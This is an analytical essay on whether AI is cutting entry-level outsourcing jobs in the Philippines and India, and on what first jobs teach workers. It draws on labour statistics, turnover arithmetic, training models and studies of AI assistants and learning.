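Filipinos call the whole outsourcing industry IT-BPM, short for information technology and business process management. Call centres employ about 89% of its workers. The call centres' trade body, the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), reports that they had 1.62 million full-time employees in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and forecasts 1.73 million for 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Its president, Haidee Enriquez, says the growth "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement".

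Employers seem to expect outsourcing employment to keep growing. In a CXAP survey covered by *Contact centers see revenue, headcount growth in 2027* (2026), 73% of respondents expected to employ more people in 2027. According to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*, more than a dozen foreign outsourcing companies have expanded in the Philippines over the past 12 months. One of them, Concentrix, expects to create 4,000 jobs at a new site in Quezon City.

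Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has made the best-known version of this case. Slok (2026) argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effect would appear first in the Philippines and India, because outsourcing accounts for a large share of employment there. But unemployment in August was near 5% in the Philippines and 6% in India, well below the 2021 rates in both countries. His explanation is the Jevons effect, in which companies buy more calls as calls become cheaper. Optimists expect the same effect in Indian software. *AI Is Likely Positive for Employment*, an earlier Apollo post by Slok, used the same test.

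Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, cites Slok's finding that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. That total evidently covers the whole IT-BPM industry, since call centres alone employ 1.68 million, but the upward trend is real and rules out the strong claim that AI has already emptied Philippine call centres.

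Growth in outsourcing employment doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because an industry total combines job losses and gains. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation.

### Why the unemployment rate is a weak test

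Outsourcing is too small a part of the Philippine economy for Slok's test to work. Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025) cites a World Bank estimate that the industry provides about 3.7% of the country's jobs. If it hired 100,000 fewer beginners in a year and all 100,000 stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by 0.19 percentage points, given a labour force of about 53 million. The rate moved by 0.7 points between July and August 2026.

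The effect on the unemployment rate would be even smaller, because many of the 100,000 would take informal work or stop looking for work, and neither group counts as unemployed.

Slok's 2021 starting point is also a problem because the Philippines was still under pandemic restrictions then, and unemployment was about 9%. Most of the decline since then is a recovery that would have happened without AI, and part of it came before ChatGPT's release.

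The decline has also stopped. Fortune (2026) put the latest Philippine rate at about 4% when it first reported Slok's argument in May, and at about 5% in the version updated by August. The official July rate came out two weeks after Slok's post. The table compares the latest three months with a year earlier, using figures from Caratiquet (2026), *Mixed labor survey results an opportunity to address challenges*; Xinhua (2026), *Philippines' unemployment rate falls to 5.3 pct in August*; and Zhou (2026), *菲律宾9月失业人数升至286万 就业市场承压*.

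| Month | Unemployment rate, 2025 | Unemployment rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| August | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| September | 3.8% | 5.4% |

The July unemployment rate of 6% was the highest since the pandemic. In *July unemployment leaps to 6 percent; highest in postpandemic era*, De Leon (2026) links it to fresh graduates who struggled to find work. According to Zhou, the labour force grew by 1.63 million people in the year to September, while employment grew by only 721,000. Among people aged 15 to 24, the labour force grew by 988,000 and employment by 606,000. Young people therefore account for about 382,000 of the 909,000 additional unemployed, or 42%.

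The rise in unemployment is weak evidence that AI is displacing workers, just as the unemployment rate was weak evidence for Slok's argument. The additional 909,000 unemployed people equal nearly half the outsourcing workforce, and nothing suggests that the industry shrank by anywhere near that much. Economists at Chinabank, quoted by BusinessWorld (2026), attributed the weakness at the start of the year to the economic slowdown of 2025. *Labor market to recover in fourth quarter, says Balisacan* (De Leon, 2026) reports that Arsenio Balisacan, the planning secretary, expects the labour market to improve as growth and public construction recover.

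Official employment figures by industry don't help much either, because the statistics agency counts call centres under "administrative and support service activities", a category that also includes security guards, cleaners and travel agents. PTV News' *PSA notes marginal movements in domestic labor market for March 2026* (2026) reports that the category employed 3.02 million people in March, up from 2.56 million a year before. In April, employment in the category was 50,000 lower than a year before, according to Human Resources Online (2026). Call centres can't have gone from booming to shrinking within a month, so the changes must come from other businesses in the category or from sampling error.

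### The lower forecast for 2028

In July 2026 the industry's umbrella body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), dropped its target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. IBPAP (2026) now projects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and describes the change as a shift "from capacity to capability". The lower figure is below the 1.9 million employed in 2025. A month earlier, CXAP was still aiming for 2.3 million workers in call centres alone, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). That is more than IBPAP's upper projection for the entire industry.

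*AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, gave several reasons for the cut, including AI. Foreign buyers are also taking longer to decide on new offshore operations, and they can choose among more locations, including Egypt, South Africa, Poland and Colombia. The low scenario also allows for policies that deter investors, a shortage of skilled workers and poor infrastructure. IBPAP hasn't published how much of the cut it attributes to each cause.

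Punongbayan thinks much of the cut corrects a target that was too ambitious to begin with. Going from 1.9 million to 2.5 million in three years would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. The new best case requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025.

This is a fair point about the old target, but IBPAP's forecasts for the years in between are less reassuring. It expects 1.96 million workers in 2026 and 1.99 million in 2027, so growth would slow to 3.2% and then 1.5%. The industry would then have to grow by 7.5% in 2028 to reach 2.14 million. If growth stayed at 1.5%, it would employ about 2.02 million people that year.

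By IBPAP's figures, revenue would grow faster than employment, with revenue per worker rising 8% before adjusting for inflation, from about $21,100 in 2025 to $22,800 in 2027. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices or a move into better-paid services such as healthcare administration. But revenue per worker would also rise if software helped each agent handle more customers.

Trade policy could slow hiring too. Manila Bulletin reports that about three-quarters of the industry's clients are in the United States. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the US telecommunications regulator would discourage companies from sending calls abroad. Punongbayan suggests that clients may be postponing expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. Such a delay would reduce vacancies for beginners much as automation would, and at the same time.

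### Layoffs, floating status and frozen hiring

Philippine outsourcing companies seldom announce layoffs. The law allows them to suspend workers for up to six months, normally without pay, which is known as floating status. Nearshore Americas reports that Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status late last year, and that TTEC, an American call-centre company, allegedly did the same to at least 1,500 people at several sites.

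Neither case is clear evidence about AI. The reason given at Wipro was poor performance. At TTEC, former employees told the labour department that they lost their work because the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract. Verizon may have moved its calls to software, to another contractor or to its own staff. Together, the cases involve about 0.1% of call-centre workers, though unions say thousands more are in the same position. People on floating status are still legally employed, so the headcount includes people with no work if companies count them in their returns to the trade associations.

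Some workers blame AI directly. A column in The Manila Times in June described a man it called Jose, who spent more than a decade at a large outsourcing firm. From about 2022 the firm automated his department's reports on agents' performance, and by last year it had cut half the department. It recorded the losses as redundancies and never mentioned automation. People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure* describes a writer, Lisa, who edited AI-generated text until her employer laid her off after eight months. She believes she and her colleagues trained the software that replaced them.

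These accounts show that some people have lost their jobs to automation, but not how many. Employers have reasons both to hide and to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Jose thinks that no company would write "due to AI" on a redundancy filing. Paul Quintos, a professor at the University of the Philippines, warns of "AI washing", in which a company presents cuts caused by weak demand as technological progress.

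Jose said that while the firm automated the reports, it froze external recruitment and moved people between departments instead. Madrid also says that companies have moved many employees affected by automation to other jobs. These transfers are good for those employees, but they leave fewer vacancies open to outside applicants.

Companies also seem to want more from the people they hire. In an older report carried by BusinessWorld, David Sudolsky, head of the outsourcing company Boldr, said that automation of the simplest e-commerce work had made it harder to hire new people or replace those who left. He doubted that the industry would again create "hundreds of thousands of jobs" for fresh graduates, and expected more jobs that require technical skills. Executives in CXAP's 2026 survey named AI and automation as the skills most in demand.

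However, executives do not necessarily require all the skills they would like workers to have. In May 2024, two CXAP board members estimated that the industry had 100,000 to 150,000 unfilled jobs, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH contact center firms continue to post slowing attrition rates* (2024). The hardest jobs to fill were in data analysis, software, accounting and cybersecurity, so the shortage may have done little to help school-leavers looking for work answering phones.

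### How many first jobs a growing industry offers

CXAP's headcount rose by about 60,000 in 2025, and newspapers reported this as 60,000 new agents hired. That was the net change. Gross hires, which include replacements for leavers, were many times larger. Two equations connect headcount to first jobs:

gross hires = workforce × share who leave in a year + growth in headcount

first jobs = gross hires × beginners' share of hires

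Suppose a workforce of 1.68 million grows by 50,000, as CXAP forecasts for call centres this year. If 30% of workers leave, firms must hire 504,000 people to replace them and 50,000 more to grow, or 554,000 in all. The table shows how the number of first jobs changes under different assumptions about how many workers leave and how many of those hired are beginners.

| Workers who leave in a year (assumed) | Gross hires | Beginners' share of hires (assumed) | First jobs | Headcount at year's end |
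|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 554,000 | 60% | 332,000 | 1.73 million |
| 20% | 386,000 | 60% | 232,000 | 1.73 million |
| 30% | 554,000 | 40% | 222,000 | 1.73 million |
| 20% | 386,000 | 40% | 154,000 | 1.73 million |

The last row has 54% fewer first jobs than the first, although the industry grows by the same amount in both. Either change alone, fewer people leaving or firms preferring experienced recruits, removes about a third of the first jobs. An association that published only the last column would report a good year in every case.

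### Replacing the assumptions with data

Published data on leavers suggest that turnover is higher than the table assumes. Newsbytes.PH's *Attrition rates in PH contact center firms continue to go down* describes a survey of call centres by the consultancy Willis Towers Watson for CXAP, then called the Contact Center Association of the Philippines. In 2022, 31% of agents resigned and employers let go of another 14.1%, 45% in total. At that rate, call centres growing as CXAP forecasts would have to hire about 806,000 people this year, sixteen for every job they add.

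Two other figures support a rate of about that size. CXAP puts the average stay with one employer at around 2.5 years (Crismundo 2024, *Flexible work arrangement slows down attrition in contact centers*). If that is the average length of a completed stay, about 40% of workers leave each year. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Labor Turnover Rates in Agricultural and Non-Agricultural Establishments* covers the broad category that includes call centres. In the first quarter of 2018, employers in that category hired the equivalent of 12.4% of their workforce and lost 11.2%. Losses at that pace come to about 45% a year. Headcount grew by only 1.3% in the quarter, so employers made almost ten hires for each job they added.

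It is unclear whether turnover has fallen since 2022. Press reports describe resignations falling from 36% in 2021 to 31% in 2022 and 19% in 2023, but the 2023 figure covers only the first six months. If the second half was similar, 38% of agents resigned that year and total turnover was about 56%, up from 45% in 2022. CXAP has not released comparable industry-wide figures since.

At least one employer, TELUS Digital Philippines, says its attrition fell by 15% in 2025, according to Context.ph's *TELUS Digital trims attrition amid AI expansion drive*. The World Bank found that call centres use AI to train agents faster and reduce turnover. If turnover across the sector fell by 15% from its 2022 level, from 45% to about 38%, firms would hire roughly 113,000 fewer people a year, more than twice the number of jobs that CXAP expects the sector to add.

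AI could reduce the number of first jobs without replacing anyone, because if it makes call-centre work more bearable, fewer agents will quit and fewer positions will open up. Managers and most of their agents would consider the improvement a success. A weak job market, such as the Philippines has had this year, has a similar effect because people are less likely to resign when few other employers are hiring.

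Nobody has published what share of hires are beginners. The Willis Towers Watson survey asked firms where they find recruits, and 83% named other outsourcing and shared-service companies, 44% other industries and 19% freelancing. Firms could name more than one source, so these percentages don't show what proportion of recruits came from each. The categories also don't separate new graduates from people who have worked elsewhere.

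The same survey allows a rough estimate of how many resignations make room for newcomers to the industry. About 64% of agents who resigned said they were moving to another outsourcing or shared-service job. Such a move leaves one vacancy and fills another, so it creates no net opening for an outsider. Newcomers can only replace people who leave the industry or fill posts added by growth.

If 64% of everyone who left, including those who were dismissed, moved to another employer in the industry, they would fill about 484,000 of this year's 806,000 hires. The other 322,000, or 40%, would come from outside the industry. If none of the dismissed agents found another job in the industry, about 473,000 hires, or 59%, would come from outside. These figures are closer to an upper limit on first jobs than an estimate of them, because the people from outside include nurses, shop supervisors and former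 agents who have come back. The figures also rely on what people planned to do when they resigned, and on turnover in a year that ended just after ChatGPT's release.

Even with those limits, the numbers are large for a country with about 850,000 new graduates a year. The beginners' share of gross hires can mislead, however. If 100,000 more agents changed employers, gross hires would rise by 100,000 and the beginners' share would fall, but the number of first jobs would stay the same.

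### The numbers that would settle it

Punongbayan argues that policymakers should watch opportunities for new entrants, but he relies on American payroll data because nobody publishes Philippine outsourcing employment by age. The most useful number would be a yearly count of people who take their first formal job in a call centre, starting in 2019, before the pandemic hiring and ChatGPT. The Social Security System, which registers private employees, could probably produce this count from its records of first contributions.

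A fall in the number of first jobs could have several causes. If turnover had fallen by a similar proportion and firms hired the same mix of people as before, the likely cause would be agents staying longer. A fall at every firm that was largest at those with American clients would suggest weak demand or trade policy. AI would be the best explanation if first jobs fell much more at firms that had put AI software on their phone lines than at otherwise similar firms that hadn't, especially if the firms using the software kept hiring experienced workers at about the same rate.

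Such a comparison requires data on each firm's gross hires by previous experience, the number of workers who left, the number on floating status, and the date the firm adopted AI. The Philippine Statistics Authority's turnover survey already separates hiring for expansion from hiring to replace leavers. It would also need to report call centres separately from security guards and cleaners, and to ask employers how many of their recruits had never worked before.

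## What entry-level jobs teach and what AI does to that training

When a call centre in Manila hires fewer beginners, the people it turns away miss out on a wage. The third premise is that they also miss out on training, and that a generation without it will be unable to do the better jobs later. Whether that is true depends on what first jobs teach.

Besides pay, an entry-level job can give a worker general skills, firm-specific skills and a work record. General skills are ones other employers would also pay for, such as calming an angry customer in English. Firm-specific skills are useful only to the current employer, such as knowing a headphone company's refund rules. A work record gives other employers evidence about a worker. For example, a call-centre agent who has arrived on time for a 9 p.m. shift for two years has shown that she is reliable, even if she learned nothing in the second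 year.

If her contractor closes, her knowledge of the refund rules becomes worthless that day, but she can still offer her English and her work record to another employer. A good course might have taught her the English, but it could not have given her two years of steady attendance at a job.

### Pay and years of work

If jobs teach people valuable things, pay should rise with experience. *Life Cycle Wage Growth across Countries* (Lagakos, Moll and colleagues, 2018) compares hourly wages in household surveys from 18 countries. It concentrates on men working full time for private employers, whose years since leaving school are a fair guide to their years at work. Wages almost double over a working life in the rich countries but rise by only about 50% in the poorer ones, which range from Chile to Bangladesh and include India. The sample leaves out Egypt, the Philippines and all of sub-Saharan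 Africa.

Comparing the pay of a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old in the same survey doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because the older man grew up when the country was poorer and its schools were worse. The researchers therefore followed each generation through its last working years. Most theories predict that experience adds almost nothing to pay by then, so the researchers attributed any change in older men's wages to growth in the economy as a whole. After they removed that growth, experience still raised pay much more in rich countries than in poor ones. Differences in schooling account for about a third of the gap. Wages also rise more slowly in manual jobs, which employ around half of workers in the poorer countries.

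A study of 145 countries by Jedwab, Romer and colleagues found that each extra year of work adds 1.7% to wages in developing countries and 3.2% in rich ones, or 18% and 37% after ten years (American Economic Association, *Implications of work experience for economic development*, 2023). The International Growth Centre's *Returns to work are lower in developing countries* reports that experience raises wages more in services, cognitive occupations, the formal sector and cities. A call-centre job has all four features, so the national average probably understates the wage growth a beginner loses by not getting one.

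Even so, moving workers into the best sectors would close little of the gap with rich countries. Office jobs in poorer countries therefore seem to lead to less wage growth than similar jobs in rich countries. One likely reason is that employers in poorer countries train fewer people, which Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2024) found by comparing firms and workers across countries in *Human Capital Investment and Development*.

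Workers also earn more over time because they find employers who suit them better, so rising pay doesn't prove that they learned anything. Finding a better match takes longer where few firms are hiring. Some evidence for learning comes from immigrants in the United States, who all work in one labour market. Lagakos, Moll and colleagues, in *Lifecycle Human Capital Accumulation Across Countries*, found that experience raises pay more for immigrants from rich countries than for those from poor ones. This could be because a year of work teaches more in a rich country, although the two groups may also differ in who chooses to emigrate.

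### What outsourcing workers learn and where they go

Beerepoot and Hendriks (2013), in *Employability of offshore service sector workers in the Philippines*, surveyed 200 workers at 14 firms in Baguio, a university city north of Manila, in 2009. The outsourcing job was the first job for two-thirds of them. When asked what they had learned, 53% mentioned basic computer skills, 46% mentioned business knowledge, and about 35% mentioned English, with a similar share mentioning communication. Most of these are general skills, though a graduate who has to learn basic computing at work was poorly taught at university.

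The larger gains came with promotion. Only 8% of workers in entry-level positions mentioned management or leadership, compared with 39% of those one step up. In the simpler kinds of work, workers got their first promotion after nine months on average. Beerepoot and Hendriks attribute this speed to the industry's rapid growth at the time. Agents who stayed on the phones described working on "automatic pilot", and most employees got no further training after their first weeks. In a call centre that has stopped growing, a new agent may therefore learn most of what the job can teach in a few months and then wait years to become a team leader.

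Competing firms in the city had offered jobs to 60% of the workers surveyed, so what they knew had value outside their own company. Asked about the next five years, 40% expected to be working abroad, 29% still in outsourcing in Baguio, and only 11% as employees in another industry in the Philippines. People in their twenties often abandon such plans.

In practice, many outsourcing workers seem to change firms without leaving the industry. *Examining the Influence of Offshore Service Jobs on Personal Circumstances and Employability* (Marasigan and Beerepoot, 2015) draws on a survey of 358 current outsourcing workers in Metro Manila and interviews with 32 people who had left the industry. More than half of the current workers had already worked for at least one other outsourcing firm, and many said they stayed because they saw few comparable jobs elsewhere. Only one of the 32 who had left had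 found her new job through a colleague from outsourcing. The researchers recruited participants through friends and students, so the sample may not be typical, but the findings fit the later survey of resigning agents, most of whom were staying in the industry.

Some skills fall between general and firm-specific. A call center agent's experience is valuable to fifty employers in Manila, but all fifty do the same work. Normally, if one of them closes, she can move to another without much harm. But if AI reduces the need for agents at all fifty at once, her skill loses value almost as if it had been specific to one firm.

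The evidence for Indian programmers is indirect. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech hire more experienced workers than new graduates, so software firms pay for skills that people learned at other software firms. But the mid-level testers and support staff whom Indian firms are now laying off also had portable skills.

### What a record is worth

Employers in Manila often reject graduates without experience and advise them to get some first, according to Marasigan and Beerepoot. Call centres matter to these applicants partly because they hire people with no experience. Field experiments elsewhere suggest that proof of work experience has value apart from any skill.

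In South Africa, Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020) sent employers applications with and without a reference letter from a former employer, and the letter raised callbacks by 60%. Amanda Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly chosen workers on an online freelance platform for short data-entry jobs and left public reviews of their work. These workers did better afterwards than similar applicants she had not hired, and more detailed reviews helped more. The jobs were too short to teach much, so most of the benefit must have come from the public record of their work.

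AI may be making other proof of ability less useful. The World Bank describes a teaching fellowship in Ghana that checked its applications a few months after ChatGPT's release. Detection software flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 60% of applicants, though such software makes mistakes. Reviewers still gave good essays higher marks, but the advantage shrank when they suspected AI. If employers trust essays and coursework grades less, they should give more weight to a year in a real job, just as such jobs become harder to get.

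### Why firms train people who may leave

When a firm teaches a worker general skills, a rival can hire that worker for slightly more pay and avoid the cost of training, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified in the 1960s. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms get round this by giving beginners routine work that earns money while they learn, so that the firm has recovered most of its costs before anyone leaves. An American law firm, for instance, can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. The Indian staffing pyramid depends on the same exchange of routine work for training.

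An invented example, in thousands of dollars, shows what happens when AI does the routine work. A junior costs the firm 10 in her first year, including training, and produces 8. In her second year she costs 11 and produces 15, but there is only a 60% chance that she stays for it. The firm's expected gain is:

(8 − 10) + 0.6 × (15 − 11) = −2 + 2.4 = 0.4

The gain is small, but the firm hires her. Now suppose AI takes over part of the routine work, leaving her less to do, and her first-year output falls to 5. The firm expects to lose 2.6 and doesn't hire her. Suppose instead that AI coaches her and halves the time she needs to learn. She then works at the second-year rate after six months, so her first-year output is the average of 8 and 15, or 11.5. The firm gains 3.9.

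| | No AI | AI does the routine work | AI coaches the junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year output minus cost | −2.0 | −5.0 | +1.5 |
| Second-year gain × 60% chance of staying | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| **Firm's expected gain** | **+0.4** | **−2.6** | **+3.9** |
| Second-year gain elsewhere if she leaves × 40% | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| **Gain to everyone together** | **+2.0** | **−1.0** | **+5.5** |

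The last two rows show a gain that the firm ignores. If the junior leaves and her skill is general, the 4 that she would have earned for the firm in her second year goes to her next employer, or to her in higher pay. The firm therefore hires her only if her first-year output is at least 7.6, although 6 would be enough for the economy as a whole. At an output of 7, the firm would lose 0.6 by hiring her, so it turns her down, even though the hire would bring a combined gain of 1.0.

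In the middle column even the wider gain is negative, so training her is not worthwhile over two years. But if she works a third year and again produces 4 more than she costs, wherever she works, the wider gain becomes 3.0. The firm, with another 60% chance of keeping her, still expects to lose about 1.2. How much society loses from the missing hire therefore depends on how long the skill stays useful. If AI can soon do the second-year work as well, the 15 also falls, and there is little point in paying to teach that work.

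Accepting lower pay could make a junior worth hiring again. In this example, her first-year cost to the firm would have to fall from 10 to 7.4. Some juniors could accept such a cut, because rank-and-file outsourcing workers in Metro Manila earned a median basic wage of 18,250 pesos a month in 2014, 80% above the minimum wage. But 37% of the workers surveyed were their household's main breadwinner, and lower pay doesn't reduce what the firm spends on a trainer or a desk.

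Acemoglu and Pischke argued in 1998 that firms sometimes train workers more than Becker's argument implies because other employers can't easily see what those workers have learned. The training firm can then pay a worker less than she produces without losing her. A clear, public record of her skills helps her change employers, which weakens her first employer's reason to train her.

### The apprentice's floor and ceiling

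Garicano and Rayo model this exchange over a whole career in *Training in the Age of AI*. A junior without savings pays for training by doing useful work for less than it is worth, and the senior passes on knowledge gradually so that she has a reason to stay. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes two ways AI changes this bargain. It raises the floor, the skill level below which software does the work almost for free. It may also raise the ceiling, the most a fully trained person can produce with AI's help.

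The result depends on the ratio of a trained worker's output to that of a novice who has only just overtaken the software. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI can then end the training altogether.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trained worker produces X a year and a half-trained one produces x. The junior works unpaid during training, but can leave at any time and earn what she produces. At an interest rate r, leaving now is worth x/r. Staying for the s years that remain is worth (X/r) × e^(−rs), because the full wage comes later. To keep her, the senior can teach no faster than x = X × e^(−rs). If training lasts T years, the value today of everything she produces for the senior is:

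profit = T × X × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The junior then knows enough on her first day to produce X/e, or about 37% of a trained worker's output, and the senior has taught her that much without getting anything in return.

Suppose software can do everything that a worker producing less than F could do. If F is below X/e, nothing changes, because the senior would have taught the trainee that much on the first day anyway. If F is higher, the senior has to teach her up to F before her work has any value. Training then shrinks to ln(X/F)/r years, and the senior's profit falls to F × ln(X/F)/r. With X at $30,000 a year and interest at 10%, the senior earns $110,000 over ten years when F is below X/e. If AI raises F to $20,000, he earns $81,000 over about four years. If AI also doubles X to $60,000, F is again below X/e, and he earns $221,000 over ten years.

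Whether outsourcing jobs meet this condition depends on how far workers can expect to be promoted. In Marasigan and Beerepoot's survey, supervisors earned 1.75 times as much as agents, and managers earned about 5.5 times as much. Pay is only a rough stand-in for output, and agents are never unpaid apprentices. But if most agents can expect to rise no further than team leader, their ratio is well below 2.72, and under the model, training them may not stay worthwhile. Software developers have more room for promotion, so a rising ceiling has a better chance of making up for the lost routine work.

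### Fewer places with the best mentors

Training can also get worse while the number of first jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each expert needs several novices for routine tasks, and a novice becomes as skilled as the expert she works for. Novices therefore compete to work for the best experts, even for very low pay. They can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, so they can offer only their labour.

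In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts, each expert needs five novices. The best 200 experts hire all the novices, and the other 800 can't attract anyone at a wage worth paying. If automation cuts the number of novices each expert needs to four, the top 200 hire only 800, and the next 50 experts hire the remaining 200. Every novice still has a job, and output rises immediately because more experts are producing. But a fifth of the new generation learns from weaker mentors and later passes on less.

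The slowdown can be large. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, a few people are far better than the rest, and α measures how rare they are. Skill then grows by a factor of n^(1/α) per generation, where n is the number of novices per expert. With α at 3, cutting n from five to four lowers growth from 71% to 59% per generation. If a generation is 30 years, annual growth falls from roughly 1.8% to 1.5%.

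Automation can also spread knowledge faster if it saves experts enough time to run more projects at once, because each expert may then take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of places for novices better, but his evidence on where displaced beginners go is anecdotal, such as reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to recruit them. He also assumes that a novice becomes exactly as good as her mentor, which is more realistic for investment banking than for handling refund calls.

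There is better evidence that nearby experts matter. Emanuel and colleagues, whose study Ide describes, used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large American company to study this. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to hire them away. So in India, a graduate who doesn't get a job at a large IT firm and joins a small local one may still miss out on training, even though she counts as employed.

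### An early assistant for customer-support agents

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up learning at work comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents, many of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for an American software company. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats to favour the habits of the best agents.

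The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents before and after they got it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most, 34% in the 2023 version of the paper. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

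Some of this was real learning, because agents who had been using the software still handled chats faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. In the hiring example, this belongs in the column where AI coaches the junior. The coaching cut the learning time by more than half.

However, the study covers only one company, and its assistant, from the early 2020s, couldn't finish a chat by itself. Garicano's *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025) distinguishes AI that assists, which helps novices most, from AI that works autonomously, which replaces them. OpenAI's Presence is the second kind. As software improves, it can therefore first help a beginner learn and later lead the firm not to hire her. The assistant also learned from chats written by experienced agents, so a call centre that stopped training people would eventually have no new experts for its software to imitate.

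### Lower entry requirements

Beginners may need less expertise of their own if AI supplies it. The World Bank's *World Development Report* charts occupations that are scarce in poorer countries and would require less expertise after AI took over some of their tasks. These occupations include software developers, user-support technicians, pharmacists, hotel receptionists and bank branch managers. The Bank suggests that a junior insurance officer could apply to run a branch once AI handles the risk and compliance work.

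This would be good news for young people whose families couldn't afford long training, and for countries short of specialists. But the chart shows estimates of what AI could make possible, not data on hiring. It also includes only occupations whose requirements would fall, so readers can't learn from it how many occupations would require more skill. In some jobs AI takes over the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones, so beginners need more skill to get in.

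Lower entry requirements don't create vacancies either. Software developers appear on the chart, yet India's IT firms hire far fewer new graduates than they did in 2022. Some jobs on the chart also don't suit first-time workers, since a bank is unlikely to appoint a branch manager who has never worked in a bank. People who already have a first job and want the next one are more likely to gain.

### Doing better work while learning less

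An officer who lets AI do the compliance work still has to notice its mistakes. Several experiments show that people can produce better work with AI while learning less.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations or asked about concepts scored higher than those who had the assistant write the code. A new graduate in a software job in Pune also learns by working through code he doesn't yet understand. But the study tested developers straight after one short task, so it didn't measure how a year of working with AI would affect his skills.

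Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse when they later sat an exam without it. A second group used a version that gave hints but not answers. They did 127% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and about as well in the exam.

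The largest losses that the World Bank reports come from Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), who studied Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. Over the six months after pupils began using AI, their homework marks rose by 18%, but their marks in monthly classroom exams fell by 20%. Pupils who kept spending as much time on their homework lost less. The pupils had chosen to use AI, and some of them may have been losing interest in school anyway. The earliest users' exam marks partly recovered, and later users' marks fell less, so people may learn to use the tools better.

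Most of these studies took place in schools or over a few hours, and many in rich countries. They still help to explain why the customer-support assistant improved skills while an unrestricted chatbot damaged them. The agents had a customer waiting and had to decide whether each suggestion was right, while a pupil could copy the answer without thinking. An Indian or Philippine employer could choose either kind of tool. The slower spread of AI in poorer countries may give schools there time to learn from others' mistakes, as the World Bank hopes, but an outsourcing firm has less time because its foreign clients decide how fast it must adopt AI.

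The World Bank also warns that firms may lose expertise as workers hand over coding or other skilled tasks to AI and forget how to do them. If firms also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will be able to catch the software's mistakes. Each firm has little reason to prevent this on its own, because much of the benefit of training goes to workers and other employers. Training subsidies are the usual remedy.

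Firms could also set aside some work for juniors to do without AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this "frontier apprenticeship" and assumes it lowers the quality of output now. The paper's model probably overstates that loss, because it doesn't distinguish between using AI to produce work and using it to learn. A tool that gives only hints can help juniors learn without doing the work for them. A call centre would still notice the loss at once, since it judges agents partly by how quickly they handle calls. The benefit would come later, and because agents change jobs so often, much of it would go to their next employer.

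## Egypt and the development strategies that count on office jobs

*AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, a 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, argues that a poor country needs an entry-level industry before it can compete in harder ones, just as a young worker needs an entry-level job before she can do a senior one. One premise of its argument is that many countries were counting on office work to be that industry.

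### Office work in place of factories

In most countries that grew rich, manufacturing, often of clothing, provided the entry-level jobs. A shirt factory could hire people straight from farms and teach them the work in weeks. It sold abroad, so its growth didn't depend on what local shoppers could afford. Imported machines and demanding foreign buyers also brought its methods close to those of rich countries, even where schools and courts worked badly. A barber can also train someone from a farm, but he sells only to local customers, and a haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago. Many economists therefore doubted that services could lift a poor country out of poverty.

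Cheap data lines made office work exportable. *Do Call Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (Oster and Millett, 2010) cites trade-body figures that put employment in India's outsourcing-related businesses at about 56,000 people in 1991 and 2.3 million in 2010. A country pursuing services-led development relies on services, especially exported ones, as other countries relied on factories. In a 2018 essay for TechCentral, a South African technology publication, a venture capitalist called the factory route the China model and the outsourcing route the India model, and argued that AI threatened emerging economies more than rich ones.

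| | Clothing factory | Exported office work | Barber's shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sell to customers abroad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can adopt rich-country methods quickly | Yes | Yes | Little to adopt |
| Hires people with little schooling | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

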